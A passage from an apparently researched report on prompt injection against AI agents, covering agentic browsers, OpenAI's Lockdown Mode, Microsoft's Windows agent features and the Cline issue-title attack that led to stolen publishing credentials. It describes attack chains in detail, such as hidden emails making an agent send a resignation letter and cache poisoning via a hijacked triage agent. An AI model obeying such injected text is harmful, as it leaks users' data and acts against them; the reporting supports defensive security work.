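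He compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that makes drivers keep their hands on the wheel. He objected more broadly that logged-in browsing leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone. Supervising an agent also takes up the time it is meant to save, and users can still miss an attack with few visible signs, such as a changed clipboard.

Confirmation requests have a related weakness. OpenAI's help page said that it had trained ChatGPT to ask before "many important actions". To the extent that these requests depend on training, they depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Even if the model asks reliably, users may not pay much attention. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites years of research finding that people did not reliably notice or act on browser warnings, and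 that frequent prompts made them less careful.

### Prompt injection as a kind of scam

On 22 December 2025 OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company found the attacks that led to the update by training a language model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises its draft and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, so it improved with practice. Access to the agent's reasoning should give OpenAI a head start over outside attackers, who cannot see it.

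The attacking model found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers and outside reporters had missed. In OpenAI's example, an attacker emails the user a hidden instruction. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

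OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent detected the malicious email and asked the user what to do. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped against other attacks. OpenAI writes in its post that agents are designed to ask for confirmation before sending email, but it mentions no such request in the resignation example.

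OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved. The Decoder called the comparison misleading, arguing that people can learn to recognise scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model that only its maker could repair. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for tricks because people do.

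The comparison with scams is reasonable as a forecast that prompt injection will persist, and it is close to David C's advice to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains. It is less useful for judging the size of the risk. A scam email that fools one person will fail with many others because people differ, but millions of people may use the same model, so a text that fools one user's agent has a fair chance of fooling others. However, OpenAI can retrain the model and protect all those users within days, which nobody can do for the victims of scams.

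OpenAI's advice to users partly supports The Decoder's complaint about responsibility. The company told them to use logged-out mode where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sensible, but it rules out much of the delegation that makes an agent attractive and relies on users to follow it every time.

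### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, a setting that disables or limits the features through which a misled model could send data out. These restrictions do not depend on the model's judgement, and the setting is not designed to stop the model from following hidden instructions. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June.

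In this mode ChatGPT browses only copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored, so no request reaches an attacker's server. OpenAI also switches off Agent Mode, file downloads and Deep Research, which gathers material from many websites. It restricts images in answers, live connections to outside services, and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever text the model produces.

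OpenAI warns on a help page quoted by Willison (2026) that injections in stored pages or uploaded files can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and accuracy. An organisation's administrators can also keep chosen apps and actions available, and an app that can send messages might reopen a route for data to leak.

Willison said the mode looked "really good". It cuts off outside communication without relying on another AI system to detect attacks. He considers outside communication by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal their data.

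That inference seems right, because OpenAI itself had said in February that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. It gave those features a standard "Elevated Risk" label in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex, and promised to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards were good enough for general use.

Stuckey replied that Lockdown Mode "is not meant for everyone". He recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and OpenAI said in its announcement that most users do not need it. This advice makes sense if the main danger is a spy targeting an executive, but it fits Brave's Reddit attack less well, because a hidden comment works on anyone who asks for a summary of the page. OpenAI can fairly answer that there is little evidence so far of criminals attacking ordinary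 users this way.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't help people who want to use the agent, because turning on its stronger protection against data theft turns off Agent Mode.

### The University of Washington's test of seven browsers

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked what happens to the same-origin policy after a prompt injection succeeds. Browsers have enforced this rule since 1995. It stops a page from one website from reading or changing a page from another, even when one contains the other in a frame, as a news page might contain an advertisement. This is why people can safely open a dubious site in one tab and their bank in another.

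*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same-origin policy as a defence against scripts that move data without authorisation. But an agent can move data without a script. If it can read and type into both the news page and the advertisement, it can copy text from one to the other as a person could, so the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to hidden instructions.

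Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the current versions of seven products on Macs in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages on two domains. On one, for example, a fictional Alice said that she liked cats, and a frame held a second page. They asked each agent to summarise what it saw, answer questions about it and type into forms, and recorded the results by hand. They note that a refusal may come from the product's design or only from the model's training, which a cleverer attack might overcome.

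The table gives some of their results, with each vendor's response to the report.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into pages when asked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Acknowledged |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No reply |
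| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No reply at first, then declined |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | Acknowledged |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | Acknowledged |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No reply |

The first four products could both read a frame from another site and type into a page, the combination needed to carry data between sites. The researchers demonstrated the theft only on Atlas, where the outer page could steal from the frame and the frame could steal from the outer page. The frame's attack is more worrying because many sites carry advertisements from strangers, whereas banks and mail services usually stop other sites from framing their private pages.

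The researchers found no working injection for the other three agents, but they did not look hard for one. When they told each agent to do what a page instructed, Atlas obeyed and the others refused. The refusals are some evidence of better training, but not of a secure design.

Atlas in agent mode, when logged in, and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that users typed into forms, even though the screen showed only dots. OpenAI's promise that the agent could not read saved passwords did not cover typed ones. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension with access to every site. On the project page for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), the researchers warn against Claude for Chrome in particular.

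Stored chats also let information pass between sites, and Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet sometimes mixed details from pages the user had visited at different times. A fake bank page could therefore leave a false telephone number in an agent's history, and the agent might give the user that number weeks later. The attack works without an injected command because the agent only has to read and repeat a false statement.

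Microsoft helped fund the work, and Edge was among the more restricted products, but Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from different sites without asking. Leo could not type into pages at all, so Brave's early 2026 product was at least consistent with the company's own advice.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. They describe the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. Their paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but according to a later University of Washington account, Perplexity declined the report. OpenAI also declined it, because the researchers had no complete prompt injection attack.

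The researchers, by contrast, call their work on Atlas a full proof of concept. The disagreement may come from their basic test, in which they told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which a real victim would not do. Vendors need to filter out speculative reports, but OpenAI had already said that injections would keep succeeding, so it had good reason to care how much damage a successful one could do. The report addressed that damage, and OpenAI could have acted on it by keeping the agent out of frames from other sites.

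The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. The firm did not name the products, because their vendors had declined coordinated disclosure and because it thought the design flaws were common to such browsers. Withholding the names made the attacks harder to copy, but it also spared those vendors public scrutiny and left their customers unable to tell whether they were affected.

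Kohlbrenner said browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and the paper recommends that users avoid them. The project page only advises caution. Roesner blamed competitive pressure for the releases and said it was still an open question how to make these browsers safe. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky product in the study, also did the least. When the user clicked a summary button, it sent the model the text of the page but nothing from frames embedded in the page.

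### Gartner's advice and the end of Atlas

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, had already published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which told organisations to keep these products out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* summarises the reasons, which include indirect prompt injection, expensive mistaken purchases and credentials lost to phishing sites. Gartner also foresaw employees telling the browser to complete their security training for them.

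Reports differ on how long the block should last. Infosecurity Magazine says it applies until organisations can adequately manage the risks, while Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm saying that security chiefs must block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". Gartner also thought that anyone was unlikely to eliminate the risks, and that cautious organisations might need long-term blocks. Some security practitioners objected that blanket bans don't last, and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser.

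Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the advice, and the Washington tests suggest that its condition was still unmet in early 2026. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) gives the closing date as 9 August. OpenAI did not list security among its reasons. James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers was harder than adding features to the ones they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026).

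Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) describes the decision to shut down Atlas as a change of strategy. OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports that OpenAI also introduced a browser that runs on the company's servers, where agents can carry out tasks.

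The remote browser could be safer if it keeps agents away from accounts open on the user's own computer. The app's browser can log in to accounts, which brings back the problem that logged-out mode avoided. The extension's safety depends on its permissions, as the Washington researchers' warning about Claude for Chrome shows.

An organisation that followed Gartner's advice by blocking Atlas would now also have to control a desktop app, an extension, and the AI features that Google and Microsoft have built into Chrome and Edge. The Washington results also suggest that a ban on every AI browser is too broad, since Firefox's summary button carries far less risk than an agent that can type into a logged-in mailbox. Administrators who can switch off individual features would do better to block agents in any product from acting in logged-in accounts.

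## Microsoft's warning to users of Windows agent features

An organisation that blocks AI browsers still has to decide what to do about agents in the operating system. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot, its assistant in Windows 11, would soon work directly on a user's files through a feature called Copilot Actions. The feature looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Microsoft suggested using it to update documents, organise files, book tickets or send emails.

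Microsoft admitted the main risk on the day of the announcement. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that malicious content in a document or an app's interface could override an agent's instructions, and the agent might then leak data or install malware. Microsoft calls this "cross-prompt injection" (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) gives the same warning.

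Most press coverage of the warning came a month later. On 17 November, Microsoft began offering Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* reported that Microsoft was then telling people to enable the features only "if you understand the security implications".

### What the agent could reach

Microsoft gave each agent its own Windows account. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in the first. Windows has long used accounts to keep one person's files away from another, and it applies the same rules to the agent. It also records the agent's actions under the agent's name.

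Once the setting was on, an agent that needed the user's files could read and change anything in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. It could also use any app installed for all users of the computer. It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, pointed out that the agents' accounts keep their access from one session to the next, whereas Windows Sandbox, an older tool for running risky programs, deletes everything when the user closes it.

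Many people keep nearly all their personal files in those six folders, and files from strangers also arrive in one of them, Downloads. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* gave the example of a downloaded PDF with hidden instructions for the agent. If the agent can also send email, it has all the elements of the lethal trifecta. The separate account protects files stored elsewhere on the computer but does little to protect those in the six folders, such as a tax return in Documents.

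Microsoft left the setting off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Turning it on brought up a notice that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*. The setting then applied to everyone who used the computer, so a family member or colleague could presumably start using an agent without seeing the notice.

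### Objections to the warning

Dan Goodin collected security researchers' reactions for Ars Technica that November. Guillaume Rossolini did not see how users could prevent such attacks, except by staying off the web. Reed Mideke argued that Microsoft, like the rest of the industry, did not know how to stop prompt injection and was shifting liability to the user instead.

Their complaint is fair when applied to ordinary users. To understand the implications, a user would need to know how often hidden instructions succeed against Copilot and which files might contain them. Microsoft's support page gave no success rates, and users can't see hidden text. The page did list the six folders, so a careful reader could move sensitive files elsewhere before turning the setting on. But Microsoft didn't suggest this, and its advice for limiting access to the folders was to turn the setting off again.

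Some critics compared the warning to Microsoft's handling of macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals used for decades to spread malware. Office warned users before running a macro, but many people ignored the warning and ran it anyway. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. An equivalent rule for agents would limit what an agent can do after it opens a downloaded file, whether or not the user read a warning.

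Approval prompts have much the same weakness. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Ars Technica that users may not understand what they are approving, or may get used to clicking "yes" every time, and that the prompt then stops being a real security boundary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research on browser warnings that supports his view, and Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users approve the great majority of its requests.

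Goodin also observed that AI features often start as options and later become defaults, whether or not users want them, and predicted the same for Copilot Actions. That has not happened so far, since Microsoft still describes the agent's access to files as the user's choice.

### Microsoft's case for the preview

Microsoft had set out its defence in October, before most of the criticism, when it announced four principles for agents in Windows. Agents have their own accounts. They start with few permissions and gain only the access that the user explicitly grants and can revoke. A trusted source must sign their software, so that Windows can block an agent that turns out to be malicious. They may collect data only for clearly defined purposes.

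The company also promised to treat the workspace as a security boundary under its usual rules for deciding which flaws to patch. If a researcher finds a way for an agent to break out of the workspace, Microsoft should therefore fix it like any other Windows vulnerability. The promise probably doesn't cover an agent that follows malicious instructions in a PDF and emails out a file from Documents, since that agent only misuses access it already has.

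The preview also excluded the European Economic Area and began with "a narrow set of use cases", according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). The Ars Technica article *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11* described the off-by-default setting and the long support page as signs that Microsoft had learned from the failure of Recall.

A frank warning and a switch are a reasonable way to start when volunteers are testing an experimental feature. However, the first version did not meet Microsoft's own principles. Microsoft's stated goal was for users to approve all requests for their data and all actions taken, but turning on one setting gave agents access to six folders.

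Microsoft narrowed this gap within weeks. On 5 December it updated the support page to describe a new test version in which Windows asked for consent before an agent opened the six folders. Users could set each agent's access to always, never, or only after a prompt. The criticism that preceded the change may have had little to do with it, because Microsoft had already promised in October to add finer controls during the preview.

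### The precedent of Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the screenshots, for example to find a web page they saw last week. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

Researchers got hold of Recall before its release. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it saved the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database file. Alexander Hagenah then published TotalRecall, a free tool that copied the data out. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes the database as unencrypted and open to any app on the machine. Malware would no longer need to monitor a user for months, because Recall had already recorded their activity.

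In June Microsoft made Recall optional, then held it back from the first Copilot+ PCs until it had made security and privacy changes, according to NewsNowGR's *Η Microsoft ΕΠΑΝΕΞΕΤΑΖΕΙ ΤΟ «AI ΠΑΝΤΟΥ» στα Windows 11*. The redesigned version, released in April 2025, encrypts the screenshots and opens them only after the user signs in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. It also tries to leave out passwords and card numbers.

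Hagenah later got into the new version too. The BL:UF reports that he needed only an ordinary Windows login, without administrator rights, and did not have to break the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that Recall was working as designed. Both accounts can be true if the redesign was meant to keep out thieves and other users of the computer, but not software running as the user. But few people who turned Recall on are likely to have known about that limit.

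### How other software makers blocked Recall

Some developers acted before Microsoft had addressed their concerns. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal turned on a "screen security" setting by default on Windows 11. Microsoft had given apps no dedicated way to opt out of Recall, so Signal marked its window as copyright-protected video, which Windows blacks out in every screenshot. This also stopped users from taking screenshots of Signal and could interfere with screen readers for blind people, so Signal let users turn the setting off.

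In July the Brave browser began identifying all its tabs to Windows as private windows, which Recall ignores. The ad blocker AdGuard added an option to switch Recall off.

These measures protected people who had never heard of Recall, as well as those whose messages would otherwise have been captured on someone else's computer. A disappearing message offers little protection if the recipient's computer takes a screenshot of it. Warning the recipient would not have protected the sender, who could not control whether Recall was on.

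Blocking an agent in the same way is harder. Signal could hide its window because it controls what the window shows, but the maker of a word processor can't easily stop an agent from reading a document saved in a shared folder, since Windows controls who can open the file.

Recall's critics also had an easier case to make, because they could show Microsoft a readable database and encryption was an obvious remedy. The critics of Copilot Actions objected to a weakness that Microsoft had already admitted and that nobody could fix. The remaining dispute was over how much the agent should be able to access and whether Microsoft should offer it at all.

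### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft cut back many of its AI features in 2026, but not its agents. In January it was still telling developers that the agent workspace offered "secure, auditable" experiences, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is encouraging developers to build next-gen AI agents for Windows 11* (2026). Windows Central then claimed, in a report summarised in Digitec's *Insider*, that Microsoft was reviewing its Copilot buttons and privately considered Recall a failure in its current form, but that work on the agent workspace would continue unchanged.

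In March Microsoft shelved plans to put Copilot into notifications and the Settings app. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, also promised better quality and fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points". Windows Latest's *Windows 11 pulls back AI as Microsoft plans to remove Copilot* (2026) reports that by May the Copilot button had gone from the Snipping Tool and Photos, while Notepad kept its AI functions under the name "Writing Tools". But in April Microsoft moved ahead with agents on the taskbar, including agents from other companies. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) says that these would also be optional.

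The most important security change was Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which the company previewed in June and released in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two initial forms. One confines a single process, such as code the model has just written, and the other gives the agent a separate session and account. Microsoft plans a stronger form based on small virtual machines, because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

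The limits on network addresses go beyond the separation of accounts that Microsoft described in 2025. Like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, they can restrict outside communication regardless of the model's output, but how well they protect users depends on how strict the list of addresses is. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that administrators would "soon" get policies for managing these containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for controlling company computers.

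On 7 October Microsoft announced that Copilot would gain access to local files and the ability to act across Windows, building on Copilot Actions. *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot* describes the company's demonstration, in which Copilot read incoming mail, found an accountant's request, gathered the tax documents and drafted a reply with the files attached. This task involves all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If an attacker were posing as the accountant, the user's check of the draft might be the last safeguard. Microsoft says that the features are opt-in and that agents have restricted folder access and separate accounts.

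Microsoft was also testing Context Vault as a replacement for Recall's approach. TechRadar's *'Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall'* calls it a reined-in alternative, and Simões (2026) reports in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* that it drops the monitoring.

Criticism clearly changed Recall in 2024, because Microsoft altered the feature within weeks of the researchers' findings and addressed the faults they identified. The evidence that criticism led to the 2026 cuts is weaker. Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls back on bringing Copilot to Windows 11 notifications* cites unnamed people who tied the cuts to complaints that AI had bloated Windows. Microsoft's spokesperson said only that features change with customers' feedback. Kundu, in *Microsoft is backing away from putting Copilot everywhere in Windows 11*, blames the backlash against Recall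 for the loss of Copilot in notifications, but Windows Central reports that the work stalled while Microsoft was busy repairing Recall.

Microsoft does not appear to have attributed any of its 2026 changes to the criticism of its prompt injection warning, but it now agrees with part of that criticism. It wrote in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, its October post on the release of MXC, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". It said it built MXC because customers otherwise had to choose between giving agents unrestricted access and blocking them.

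## The unanswered report to Cline and the attack that followed

Microsoft replied to its critics even when it rejected their complaints, but the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, left a private report of a serious flaw unanswered for 39 days in early 2026. By the time they acted, an intruder had probably stolen the credentials they used to publish their software. Eight days later, someone used one of those credentials to release an unauthorised version. The attack is one of the few documented cases of prompt injection being used outside a researcher's demonstration.

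Programmers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. The flaw came from an AI agent that Cline's maintainers used to run their own project on GitHub, not from either product, so users could not have avoided it by changing a setting.

### From an issue title to the release process

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue" on a public project to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues and write first replies. The agent was part of a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs on its own machines. The workflow copied each issue's title into the model's prompt and allowed the model to run commands. Anyone could therefore write a title that caused Claude to install and run their software. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection*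 that this worked every time he tried it on a copy of the project.

Controlling the sorting agent alone would have gained an attacker little, because its workflow could not change Cline's code or publish anything, and the only secret directly within reach was a key for Anthropic's service. But workflows in the same project can share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same components every time. Another Cline workflow, which published a test version each night, loaded components from the shared cache and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could put tampered components in the cache and wait for the nightly workflow to run them.

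The credentials for publishing nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension tie credentials to the publisher, and npm, the registry that distributes the CLI, ties them to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both nightly and ordinary releases. An issue title could therefore lead to a malicious update for all of Cline's users, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

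Checking the sorting agent for the lethal trifecta would have missed most of this danger, because the valuable secrets were in a different workflow. Saoud Rizwan of Cline acknowledged afterwards that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text in such a system is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". His statement, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), largely confirms Khan's account of the flaw and the dates.

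### The timeline

Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. The table combines his dates with Rizwan's and with those in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury, a security researcher, recovered his dates from a public archive of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting agent |
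| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw |
| 2 January | Khan's test attacks are visible on a public copy of the project |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens a hostile issue on Cline's real project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflow fails in ways that suggest tampering |
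| 7 February | Khan emails Cline again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and begins replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen credentials still work, and he tells Cline |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes cline@2.3.0 with a stolen credential |
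| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline releases a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 UTC | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Cline's assurance of 11 February was wrong. Its staff had replaced the credentials for the editor extension, but on npm they had deleted the wrong token (a long password that lets a program publish) and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that they checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, but that this page did not show the exposed one. In its 11 February message, Cline also told Khan that an audit had found no unauthorised releases and that users did not need to do anything. Six days later it wrote again to say he had been right about the credentials.

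### What the release installed

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version, plus an instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. Its developers had nothing to do with the attack.

The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The firm's report, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), gives a figure of about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew support for the version. That figure is plausible, because AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes another firm's estimate of 90,000 downloads in an ordinary week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected could be much lower, because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations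 that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Likhith called OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run a permanent background service with access to passwords and files. He also cited a critical vulnerability, but it affected older versions, and the release fetched the latest one. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release did not start the background service. He rated the impact low and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's assessment is more convincing, since an installed agent can do nothing until someone starts it.

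Cline also rated the incident low in its security advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces. Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". Cline rated the effect of the release, while Bargury was considering the stolen credentials, which would have let the attacker publish almost anything. The low rating was reasonable for someone deciding what to do about OpenClaw. However, the advisory mentioned only a compromised token, not prompt injection or the sorting agent, and Cline did not publish its own full explanation until a week later.

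### Silence as the cause

Khan thought publication had worked after private reporting failed. "I guess full disclosure works?" he wrote after Cline removed the agent. Cline largely agreed, telling him on 11 February that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that a report made on 1 January should not have needed public disclosure to get attention. Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, also blamed Cline for failing to handle the report promptly.

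The evidence for this view is strong. Cline ignored the original report and three reminders over more than five weeks, then removed the flaw within half an hour of Khan's post. The repair was also much easier than for Devin or Comet, because Cline only had to switch off a convenience for its own staff rather than restrict a product it was selling.

Khan waited 39 days, slightly less than the CERT Coordination Center's usual 45. He had been checking Cline's workflows for signs of attack, and the failures starting on 31 January resembled the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. If an intruder already had access, another week of secrecy would mainly have kept users from finding out.

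### Whether publication helped the attacker

The order of public events suggests a different explanation, in which Khan published a method and an attacker used it before Cline had secured its credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives that impression by saying that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Snyk, a security company that partners with Cline, mentions the earlier workflow failures but leaves open whether an attacker caused them.

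Bargury first suspected the same thing, but found that the dates did not fit. The hostile issue appeared on Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. Whoever opened it closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The original title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests.

Khan had tested on a copy of Cline's project because testing on the original could have disrupted it. But the copy was public, and so were the issues in which he tried out his injections. He confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been "public until recently". *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes an update in which Khan said that a different actor had found his demonstration there and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials.

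So an attacker got the method from Khan's tests, not from his blog post. Someone who first read about it in the post would have had about half an hour to attack the sorting agent. The nightly workflow, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, would also have had to load the tampered files before Cline stopped it from using the cache later that day. That is possible but very unlikely, especially given the earlier attack.

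It is less certain that the January intruder also published the February release. Bargury attributes both to one account with high confidence and believes its owner was a bug hunter. The day before the attack on Cline, the account was used to target a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people looking for flaws. The harmless payload and the anonymous warning about working credentials are also consistent with a bug hunter. But Bargury's evidence ties the account only to the January attack. An earlier draft of his findings, preserved in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), raised the question of whether a third person had obtained the stolen tokens, and his final report does not really settle it.

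Khan's post could still have influenced the timing. Whoever held the credentials appears to have published nothing with them before 9 February, and the anonymous email arrived the day after the post. The attention might have encouraged that person to prove that the npm token still worked. But publication almost certainly reduced the danger overall, because without the post Cline would probably have left all the stolen credentials active, including those for the editor extension. The extension updates automatically for many users, so a malicious version of it could have done far more damage than version 2.3.0.

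The amount of detail in the post is harder to defend, as it was with Rehberger's post on Codex. Khan included an example of a working issue title and pointed to his public tool while Cline's agent was still running. He also described the risk and told users to disable automatic updates, and he could have done both without giving the wording. But a vaguer post might not have prompted Cline to act, just as Rehberger's vague public ticket about OpenHands achieved little.

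### What would have prevented the release

Cline had 27 days between Khan's report and the hostile issue. If anyone had read the report and switched off the agent in that time, the January attack would have failed. Cline could have avoided the problem from the start by not letting the agent run commands, which it hardly needed for sorting issues. Khan also recommended keeping the cache out of any workflow that holds publishing credentials, and using separate credentials for nightly versions. With either measure, an attacker who took over the sorting agent still could not have published ordinary releases.

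After the theft, Cline could still have prevented the release by testing whether the old npm token worked instead of relying on the management page. The anonymous warning gave it a specific reason to do so a week before the release. Plate points out that Cline had adopted npm's "trusted publishing", which accepts releases from an approved workflow without a long-lived token, but had apparently not turned off the older, token-based method. Turning it off would have made the stolen token useless even if nobody revoked it.

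Khan could have made his test copy private. That would probably have stopped this intruder, who seems to have copied his wording. It would not have made Cline safe, because the security firm Aikido had already published a description of the same kind of misconfiguration, and other researchers have found similar weaknesses in GitHub agents that AI vendors themselves supply. When Cline did not respond, Khan could also have asked the CERT Coordination Center to try to reach the company. He made a reasonable effort to reach it himself, and another researcher raised the matter for him in Cline's Discord chat.

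Cline's failures therefore matter more than Khan's. Others could have worked out the method that Khan's mistake exposed, but only Cline could remove the agent and revoke the credentials. An embargo protects users only if the vendor is working on a fix, and for 39 days nobody at Cline appears to have worked on one.

Cline has since removed the sorting agent permanently and says any replacement will have read access but won't be able to run commands. It now publishes to npm only through approved workflows and tests old credentials directly when it replaces them. Rizwan also promised a formal process for security reports, with reply deadlines and active monitoring of the security inbox. Cline later fixed an unrelated flaw in its dashboard. Rapid7 lists a CVE and a corrected version for that flaw, but neither shows how quickly Cline answered the person who reported it.

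## Bounties without public advisories in the Comment and Control case

Cline's maintainers had set up their own sorting agent, but AI vendors also supply ready-made agents for GitHub. On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three of them: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He named the method Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the term for the channel an attacker uses to direct a hijacked machine.

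Unlike Cline, all three vendors answered the private reports, and they paid bounties. But none published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, so most users could not have learned of the flaws before Guan described them.

### Secrets within reach of strangers' text

Like Cline's sorting agent, each of these agents reads outsiders' text in an automated job that holds credentials, such as a key for the AI vendor's service and a token for changing the project. Guan first attacked Anthropic's tool, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same idea on the other two.

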